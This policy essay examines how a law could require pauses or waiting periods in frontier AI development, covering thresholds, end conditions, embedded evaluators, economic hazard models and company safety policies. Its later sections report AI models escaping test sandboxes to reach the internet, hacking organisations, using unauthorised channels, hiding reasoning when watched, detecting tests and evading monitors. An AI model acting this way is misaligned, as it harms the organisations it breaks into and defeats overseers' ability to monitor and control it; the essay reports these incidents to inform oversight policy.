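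The companies could agree to slow down without a law, but agreements between competitors can violate antitrust rules. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei suggests limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Inc. Russia reports that Altman has said the main difficulty is slowing down in a way that neither looks like collusion nor lets the biggest developers use regulation to close the market. A statute would deal with the collusion problem because the law, not an agreement between competitors, would require the companies to slow down.

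A partial pause would still need a rule about who is covered. The framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The second condition would exempt most small companies, which partly addresses Sacks's complaint about smaller rivals. Of the three invented developers in the section on thresholds, Alder and Birch would have to wait, but Cedar would not.

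A waiting period also has to cover other companies' models. If the law only restricted a developer's use of its own new model, two competitors could each use the other's. Drafters can prevent this by restricting the use of any frontier model that finished training too recently, whoever owns it, and by holding contractors who do research for a covered company to the same rule.

### What starts the pause

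A waiting period starts when training ends, so nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. Companies would still have some control over when it starts. One could declare a model finished, keep improving it during the 60 days, and then start using a much better version. The law could restart the clock after any major update, but it would then have to define "major." Anthropic's own rule adds the condition that the model must advance the frontier.

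The AI Futures Project would tie stronger measures to the Automated Coder milestone described earlier. Its researchers' median forecasts for reaching that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits should begin today. Some think starting now would clearly do good, while others expect little or no benefit. All of them want the government to try a moderate version immediately so that it learns how to run a strict one. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the government specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. It also recommends giving companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work if research passes that point.

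A recent dispute shows how hard it could be to agree that AI research has passed such a point. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. A few days later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Dean Ball recounts in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind doubted METR's result. Some sceptics objected that Anthropic had removed too much data from the public report, while others attributed the faster progress to rising spending on computing power. If the law required a pause once AI had doubled the speed of research, both sides could take those arguments to court.

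### What ends it

A fixed end date is easy to agree on and check, but the pause then ends whether or not anyone has used it to make AI safer. The main alternatives are to continue the pause until safeguards improve or until a new institution is set up.

Altman and Brockman's essay of 30 November takes the first approach. It proposes limits on superintelligence, each of which AI could pass only once further safeguards were in place. They argue that even a system designed to follow instructions could escape human control if people could no longer understand its decisions. Business Standard reports that evaluations and "monitorability", meaning how well people can follow what a system is doing, would help to decide when to add safeguards. Companies would share common standards so that those that took longer over safety wouldn't lose out. There is still no agreed way to measure the gap between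 a machine's abilities and a person's.

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a common ceiling on capability that would remain until laboratories could monitor their models better (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026). He would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts the next token in a fixed set of text. On a sample of OpenAI's internal code, the prediction error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 (lower is better). Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he can't say which ones. He would combine this measure with others because laboratories train on different data and a model can become more capable after pretraining without any change in its prediction error.

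A condition based on safeguards also needs reliable safety tests. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A statute should therefore specify what happens when tests are inconclusive. A pause that continues until a company proves its model safe could last for many years, but one that ends unless someone proves the model dangerous may achieve very little.

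The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, would impose a pause until comprehensive federal regulations are in place, according to Common Dreams. Other summaries say the pause would last only until a federal safety agency exists. That could end it years earlier, because Congress could create an agency with one vote, and the agency might then take years to write the regulations.

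Companies normally benefit when Congress fails to act, but under either version of the bill they would need Congress to act before they could resume. That gives them a reason to support regulation, though probably the weakest regulation that would end the pause. People who want a permanent halt could also get one by blocking every set of rules. A compromise bill could avoid this by ending the pause on a set date if the government hadn't finished its work, but companies would then have a reason to slow that work.

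### Who checks

In his September essay, Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. These outsiders work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, as some bank supervisors do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Anthropic agreed to an outside assessment by METR in October. But Zvi thinks the companies that invited evaluators in are not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

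Without evaluators, the public has to trust the company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an engineer's blog post, complains that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. This is a fair criticism of any voluntary rule. A statute could address it by letting evaluators inspect the exempt work and report violations directly to the regulator.

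How much access the evaluators need depends on the rule. The AI Futures Project suggests that whistleblowers might be enough to enforce limits on computing power if the penalties were harsh, although it would prefer auditors. The nine-month rule requires somebody to examine what the models are doing. The group suggests that AI could do some of this auditing, because the company could protect its secrets by erasing the AI auditor's memory afterwards.

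### Objections from both sides

Many safety advocates think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI says the waiting periods are "too fast" and wouldn't stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They fear that companies would keep taking the same risks with official approval.

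This is a serious objection to a regulator that approves individual models, but a much weaker one to a waiting period, which applies to every new frontier model regardless of test results. It also counts against their own organisation's fourth option, a limit on assessed risk, because that depends on the same uncertain judgements.

Zvi supports compulsory risk assessments but can't see how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and a separate policy of its own. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If Amodei would, his main objection to a pause is that other countries would keep going, and a treaty might resolve that. Amodei's essay also gives AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely as reasons against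 a pause, and a treaty would address neither.

Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, likes the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was its own October draft, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei says one of his top priorities will be to get as much of the five principles as possible into law. Bullock proposes that someone write a strong bill based on the essay and see whether Anthropic supports it.

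Critics in the industry worry more about the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says Amodei has written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects that companies with large legal teams will end up writing the rules aimed at them and keeping others out. Fist and colleagues share some of this concern and want to avoid creating a regulatory system that is likely to be misused.

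A fixed waiting period gives officials less room for favouritism than a power to judge each model's risk. The power to extend the period is more open to abuse, but the law could limit this by requiring every extension to apply to all covered companies and to expire unless the agency renewed it with published reasons. Incumbents would also gain less from a waiting period than from most rules, because it would hold back the leading companies and give those below the threshold time to catch up. A law that included all five of Amodei's principles would be harder to defend against charges of favouritism, because officials could also block individual models.

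Ball objects to treating all AI-assisted AI research as dangerous. He now works at OpenAI, but he was writing in a personal capacity, before Amodei's second essay. He argues in Hyperdimensional that developers have long used AI to improve AI, and that restricting this would harm economic growth and national security. He would support laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. A waiting period goes further, because it would also restrict a researcher who checks every line the new model writes. An exemption for closely supervised work would meet his objection, but an auditor would then have to decide whether the researcher had read the code.

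## Estimating what a partial pause buys

A delay of 90 days or nine months is worth having only if it makes AI safer, and most estimates of how much safer are guesses. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to calculate the safety gain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company whose government limits both how dangerous its work may become and how late its models may arrive.

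Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example. In that example, takeoff, the period from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts, lasts 18 months at full speed. The risk is the 75 percent described earlier, or about 40 percent with regulation, and the US has room for about a year of delay. These numbers are the group's judgments, not measurements, and Gan's results are not evidence that they are right.

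### How the model works

At full speed, the company gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months, whatever the government does. Better models also speed up research, so progress is slow for a year and then very fast, with the second half of the capability scale covered in the last three months.

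Running AI models and building stronger ones are both dangerous. The danger from running a model accumulates over time, because the model has more chances to escape control. Building a stronger model is dangerous because nobody knows yet how it will behave, and this danger depends on how far capability advances rather than how long the advance takes. Unless the company learns something in the meantime, a slowdown therefore increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. Safety research reduces both dangers by the same proportion, and in the basic version of the theoretical model, what researchers learn from weak AI models protects people equally well from strong ones.

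The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it hasn't happened yet. Here a catastrophe means that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Adding up the hazard over all the months gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.386. Halving that H reduces the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5. Because the hazard is a rate, it can be above 1. At the end of the full-speed scenario it reaches 1.2 a month, which would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it stayed at that level for a month.

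### Why a law can't safely promise both low risk and a short delay

Suppose a law caps the hazard, and Gan sets that cap at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The law also requires that no level of capability arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months and all of them at least 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded numbers). The company has 30 months, the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57, so if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the company can't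 keep both promises, however it arranges the work.

The assumed productivity is a guess, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI. Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgment that regulation could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, treating the regulation as a 12-month pause. On that basis, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twenty times as much computing power makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because of diminishing returns.

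If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 and Gan resets the ceiling to match, the minimum productivity falls only from 0.57 to 0.50.

### Learning first, then catching up

Even a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because a company that does only safety research never builds the next model. Gan therefore describes a plan that a company could follow, called learn-then-replay. The company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed research schedule with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent continues to go to safety research, and every new model arrives exactly a year late.

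This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any plan would work. At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2 percent at the assumed productivity. Gan compares the 8 percent with 75 percent at full speed, but the 75 percent was calculated at the assumed productivity. The risk at full speed would be higher if safety research were less productive, so the comparison understates the plan's benefit.

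The plan reduces the value of the company's services over five years by 13 percent. It is more disruptive than that figure suggests, because customers get nothing for 30 months. The five-year loss is small only because computing power grows so fast that the first two years account for about 7 percent of the five-year total. The company would also have to increase its computing power 32-fold during those 30 months without selling anything, and the model doesn't include a source of funding for that.

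If better evidence assured the government that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, the company could spend 7.5 months on safety alone and then serve customers while it catches up. The five-year loss from the promises would fall to 4.1 percent, although about half the value of the first two years would still be lost. The remaining risk would be 8 percent instead of 2 percent, because the company would do only as much safety research as the ceiling requires.

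### Early and late pauses

In the simplest version of the model, a month's pause is worth

(knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard of running the current model

At the start of takeoff, with the usual safety share, the value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 of cumulative hazard avoided, because the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. By month 16 the value is negative, because the company would be running a dangerous model while it waited, with little future danger left to prevent. A 12-month pause at the start, with the research computers moved to safety work, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

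The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in takeoff, when smarter AI can help with the safety work. Gan tests this by letting safety research become three times as productive as models improve, and an immediate pause is still best. Waiting is better only if knowledge gained early also loses half its value by the end. In that case, the best pause starts in month nine and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. If Gan is roughly right, a legislator who is unsure about timing would lose little by pausing early. But the same loss of value would rule out learn-then-replay, which would then need safety research to be 1.07 times as productive as Gan assumes.

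Even if safety research is useless, an early pause reduces the risk by about five percentage points. The company's computing power grows during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that starts in month 15 increases the risk by nearly eight points. If the danger rises more than in proportion to the speed of building models, the rush after an early pause could cancel its benefit.

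### Six rules compared

Gan also compares six rules based mostly on the AI Futures Project's proposals. All except the safety minimum use the full year of permitted delay. Full speed carries a 75 percent risk in every column.

| Rule | Risk if safety research is as productive as assumed | If half as productive | If a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 16% | 40% | 60% |
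| 12-month pause, research computers moved to safety | 20% | 40% | 54% |
| Minimum share for safety, taken from customers | 46% | 60% | 68% |
| 12-month pause, all computers serving customers | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 65% | 96% | 99% or more |
| Only older models allowed in AI research | 68% | 81% | 87% |

The rules that move computing power into safety research do best. The ban on newer models does badly because it delays the company mainly near the end, when running a model is most dangerous. Gan sets the ban's lag at 21 months so that it uses the full year. The table therefore doesn't show what the nine-month version or Amodei's 60 to 90 days would achieve.

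The hazard ceiling leaves a 65 percent risk of catastrophe, while learn-then-replay leaves only 2 percent under the same ceiling and deadline. In the table, the company does nothing unusual until it reaches the ceiling in month 13, and then stays there for many months. A hazard of 0.0492 for 30 months would allow a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A bill that limits monthly risk should therefore also limit total risk, or require a set amount of safety research before a company gets near the ceiling.

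### Which promise gives way

If safety research is less productive than expected, a rule that fixes shares of computing power or the length of a pause leads to higher risk, because it also fixes the dates. A ceiling on monthly risk leads to a longer delay instead. Keeping Gan's original ceiling would take 25 months of delay if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A bill can guarantee limits on both risk and delay only if its drafters know a minimum productivity for safety research, and at present they don't.

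Negotiators will be tempted to promise both a ceiling and a deadline anyway. The ceiling would satisfy legislators who fear a catastrophe, and the deadline would satisfy those who fear losing to China. Both groups could vote for the bill without deciding what happens if the company reaches the deadline and its models are still too dangerous. Somebody would have to decide later, probably in a crisis. It would be better for the bill to specify which promise takes priority, or at least who decides. Legislators could also pay for research into how much safety work reduces risk, since a reliable minimum estimate of that reduction would let them promise more.

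### How much delay the US lead allows

The 12-month deadline comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimated in August 2026 that the US was four to eight months ahead of China and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped. ChinaTalk's estimate is similar, assuming China couldn't learn from the US.

The longer the permitted delay, the less productive safety research needs to be. With Gan's ceiling unchanged, it would need to be at least 0.72 times as productive as Gan assumes if the US could delay by only six months (17.2/24), and 0.41 times if it could delay by two years (17.2/42). The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement with China could allow a delay of years, and potentially decades. With a five-year delay, the minimum would fall to 0.22.

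Using the whole year would leave the US level with China. A pause before takeoff might also use up some of the lead the US needs later, but the AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet keep their models safe from foreign governments. If they improved their security during a pause, the US could end up further ahead than if it had raced and let China steal the results.

### Rivals who respond

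Gan's deadline is fixed, but China would respond to an American pause. It might slow down too, or it might spend more on AI because it saw a chance to win. The AI Futures Project says the US could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. If that happened during the first year of learn-then-replay, a company would have more safety knowledge but no better models than when it stopped.

American companies also compete with one another. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each want to arrive first, although a catastrophe caused by any of them would ruin them all. If they race, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries the usual 75 percent risk. If they instead agreed on a binding rule that maximised their joint profits, takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent. This calculation leaves out their revenue along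 the way, which would make so long a wait less attractive, and the public's losses from a catastrophe, which would make it more attractive.

With at most 12 months of delay, the best common rule for the companies still leaves a 47 percent risk. Under that rule, they would use 7.7 percent of their computing power for capability research and the usual 5 percent for safety. The first rule in the table above has the same research share and also takes 30 months, but it puts 25 percent into safety and leaves a 16 percent risk. A bill that slows companies down without specifying how they must use the time would give up most of the benefit.

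Requiring safety work without limiting speed has the opposite problem, because the companies would race harder. If the law made all three spend 25 percent on safety, the risk would fall only to about 54 percent. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed, so Gan expects little slowing from it.

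### Nobody can measure the hazard

A government can't measure a hazard of 0.0492 a month the way it can count chips, so it would have to ask assessors, who might disagree as much as A and B did. If one put the risk at full speed at 60 percent and another at 5 percent, the first assessor's hazard in Gan's model would be about 18 times the second's, a difference of roughly four halvings. The company would need at least 15 months of safety research to get under the ceiling by the first assessor's figures, and about three months by the second's. That gap of about 12 months is as long as the entire permitted delay.

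This is the best argument for rules about computing power, which an auditor can check without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But the two rules that do best in the table depend on companies using the computers for real safety research, which is much harder to check.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A government could also adopt an adaptive speed limit instead of promising a fixed number. Under this proposal, from *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), the regulator caps how far a company may scale up a technology by each date and updates the cap as evidence comes in. Some of that evidence comes from using the technology and some from waiting, as when a side effect takes years to appear.

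Koh and Sanguanmoo, two MIT economists, consider a company that knows at least as much as the regulator, and that gains more than society does if the technology turns out well or loses less if it turns out badly. The regulator caps the company's pace at the one it would choose if it ran the company itself, and the company is free to go slower. If a company this eager for growth still holds back, it has probably seen a reason to wait, and society benefits from its caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case across everything the company might know or want. They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

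The proof allows for a regulator who is uninformed about the company, but not for one who is wrong about the technology. A regulator with A's beliefs would set a much lower cap than one with B's, and both would be following the theory correctly. The model also has only one company and no foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal.

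Of the current proposals, Amodei's waiting period, which an agency could extend, is the closest to an adaptive limit. To make it adaptive in both directions, the law would also have to let the agency shorten the wait when the evidence is reassuring. That might win over some sceptics, but companies would lobby for a shorter wait after every good test result. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how anyone would monitor and enforce it.

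## Keeping a promise to pause

Any limit on AI development depends on companies obeying it even when doing so is against their interests. Frontier companies have made conditional promises to pause since 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each temporarily stopped some of their work. No law required those pauses, so they are the best evidence of how far a company will go to restrict itself.

### The pledge of 2023

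Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, was a compromise between pausing development and continuing it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements.

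Anthropic argued that this approach dealt with catastrophic risk while still rewarding useful products and progress on safety. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its own policy and hoped that every frontier developer would adopt one. OpenAI announced in October 2023 that it was writing a similar policy. It already shared a board with Microsoft that approved the release of models above a certain capability, but not their training. Company frameworks later became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

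The scheme offered much less to people who wanted training to stop in 2023. Anthropic defined the levels, ran the tests and decided whether its models had passed. It hadn't yet written the safeguards for ASL-4 and promised only to write them before its models reached ASL-3. An early outside review, IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, tentatively suggested defining the levels by numerical risk thresholds, so that ASL-3 would begin at a hundredth of the risk that defined ASL-4, with both measured before any safeguards were applied.

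Another weakness was that a company that pauses alone doesn't stop its rivals. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper, describes four ways for developers to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. They could also hire a single auditor and all pause if any one company's model failed, or the law could require both the tests and the pause. Anthropic's pledge was the voluntary kind.

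Anthropic also acknowledged that the higher levels might need research breakthroughs, because developers generally couldn't yet produce positive evidence that a model was safe. A pause that depends on a breakthrough has no predictable end. Anthropic therefore gave up little by making the promise in 2023, when the models were weak, and would give up the most when it had to pause.

### The rewrite of February 2026

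Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops the company's earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It relies on a safety roadmap, published risk reports, outside review of those reports, and recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

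The main argument for the change was about competitors. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. But he concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

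Karnofsky is right that the escape clause was there from the start. That should worry anyone who accepted the policy as a substitute for a law, because the clause covered the most likely problem, which was that rivals wouldn't follow.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi complains that Anthropic has basically given up hard barriers to releasing a model and will instead argue, to its own satisfaction, that the benefits exceed the risks. The problems he lists include slow government action, too little preparation for ASL-4, and requirements that changed "somewhat when inconvenient". He still credits the company for breaking its commitments openly, which he thinks is better than changing them quietly just before a release.

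The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions since the original, five of them in 2026. Some may be minor, but Anthropic can make major revisions without anyone's permission. Breaking a promise in this policy also doesn't necessarily lead to a fine in California, because Anthropic keeps a separate framework for the state's law.

### Exceptions for rivals

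OpenAI has an exception too. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. "High" models need adequate safeguards before release, and "Critical" models also need them during development. Besides the exception for rivals' high-risk systems described earlier, OpenAI didn't rule out releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian report based on Fortune's coverage.

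OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's because it depends on a rival's release, which everyone can see. Anthropic's depends on a judgement about who is ahead, and a close race is enough for it to apply.

Even the narrower exception can apply quite often. Suppose a company has four rivals, and each has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards in a given year. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 percent. The least careful company could then free all the others from their promises. A law could narrow the exception further by requiring a company to prove to a regulator that the rival's model was comparable before the company relaxes its own safeguards.

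### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found that the models, which were running with reduced safeguards, had also exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and communicated through unauthorised channels.

The next few months brought several pauses:

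| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length and exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its Astra model might be "Critical" at hacking | Reinforcement learning (training by feedback) on models meant for release | Two weeks, while OpenAI strengthened its security and monitoring |
| Anthropic, August | Followed break-ins by Claude during tests | Outside hacking evaluations and some riskier training | Several weeks |
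| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Most work with its most capable models | 11 days; resumed after repairs and tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | A public release planned for October | Shelved, with no condition for release reported |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | None; Anthropic raised its own standard | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

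OpenAI's August pause came closest to putting a written if-then rule into practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level, for which its framework requires safeguards during development. Many Astra workloads then stayed on hold until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI describes the pause as keeping its promise to slow or stop work it can't adequately safeguard.

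The halt was narrow, however. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development*, smaller-scale training and testing continued, as did customer products. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers six days later. OpenAI itself decided throughout whether the new safeguards were good enough.

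OpenAI also introduced a much smaller conditional pause that legislators could learn from. If its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An inconclusive answer therefore stops the work, whereas under most of the proposed laws the company could continue. The monitoring takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

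The September pause began after an internal research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so the incident probably happened on 20 September, the date in Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, probably by mistake.

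To decide whether it could resume training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's account in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found, barred internet access for frontier training and resumed. It claimed only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

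The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days late. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

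While training was still halted, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product, though it could still sell the previous version.

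On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

Anthropic's later delay to pretraining was different because no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after an IPO that raised $81 billion, so it was willing to disappoint new shareholders a little, but six weeks is a short test of that willingness. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei first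 called for a slowdown.

These pauses held partly because they were short and solved a problem the companies wanted solved anyway. No company wants its models breaking into other people's systems, and OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Engineers could fix much of the problem in days or weeks. OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position, but its two training halts lasted only about 25 days in total, compared with a year in Gan's model. These halts are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year over a problem nobody knows how to solve, which is what the 2023 pledge might have required of Anthropic.

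They also depended on the companies admitting what had happened. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, KTVU reports, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. If an incident is supposed to trigger a pause, someone outside the company needs to be able to find out about it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's first essay, published on 12 September, proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators for this purpose. He was worried by the Hugging Face incident and by how quickly AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also proposed that democratic governments and companies coordinate on common limits, and that governments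 then seek agreement with authoritarian countries.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who were to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment to evaluators. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise everyone would know it was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

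The two companies have since agreed to quite different terms. At Anthropic, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the withheld information. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

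OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce gets six weeks to review some of the company's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models used only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

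None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though such checking was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. METR could probably tell if Anthropic broke a promise to pause, but OpenAI's evaluators might learn of a broken promise only by accident. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. They are in dispute with their former employer, but the published terms support their claim.

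Money may also affect what evaluators are willing to say. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing other significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds.

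An evaluator with the right to publish can embarrass a company that breaks a promise, which might matter a good deal if the company sells itself on safety. But the evaluator can't fine the company or stop a training run.

### The letter, the accord and the hotline

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was published in July 2026 and has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, but they don't promise to slow down, or to stop work if their employers refuse to slow down, so they have made no commitment that anyone could check or that they could break.

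The letter may still make a later agreement easier. Each company might privately want to slow down while assuming the others don't. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, says he signed the letter because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need a way to coordinate. After July, a chief executive could no longer easily claim nobody at rival companies was interested.

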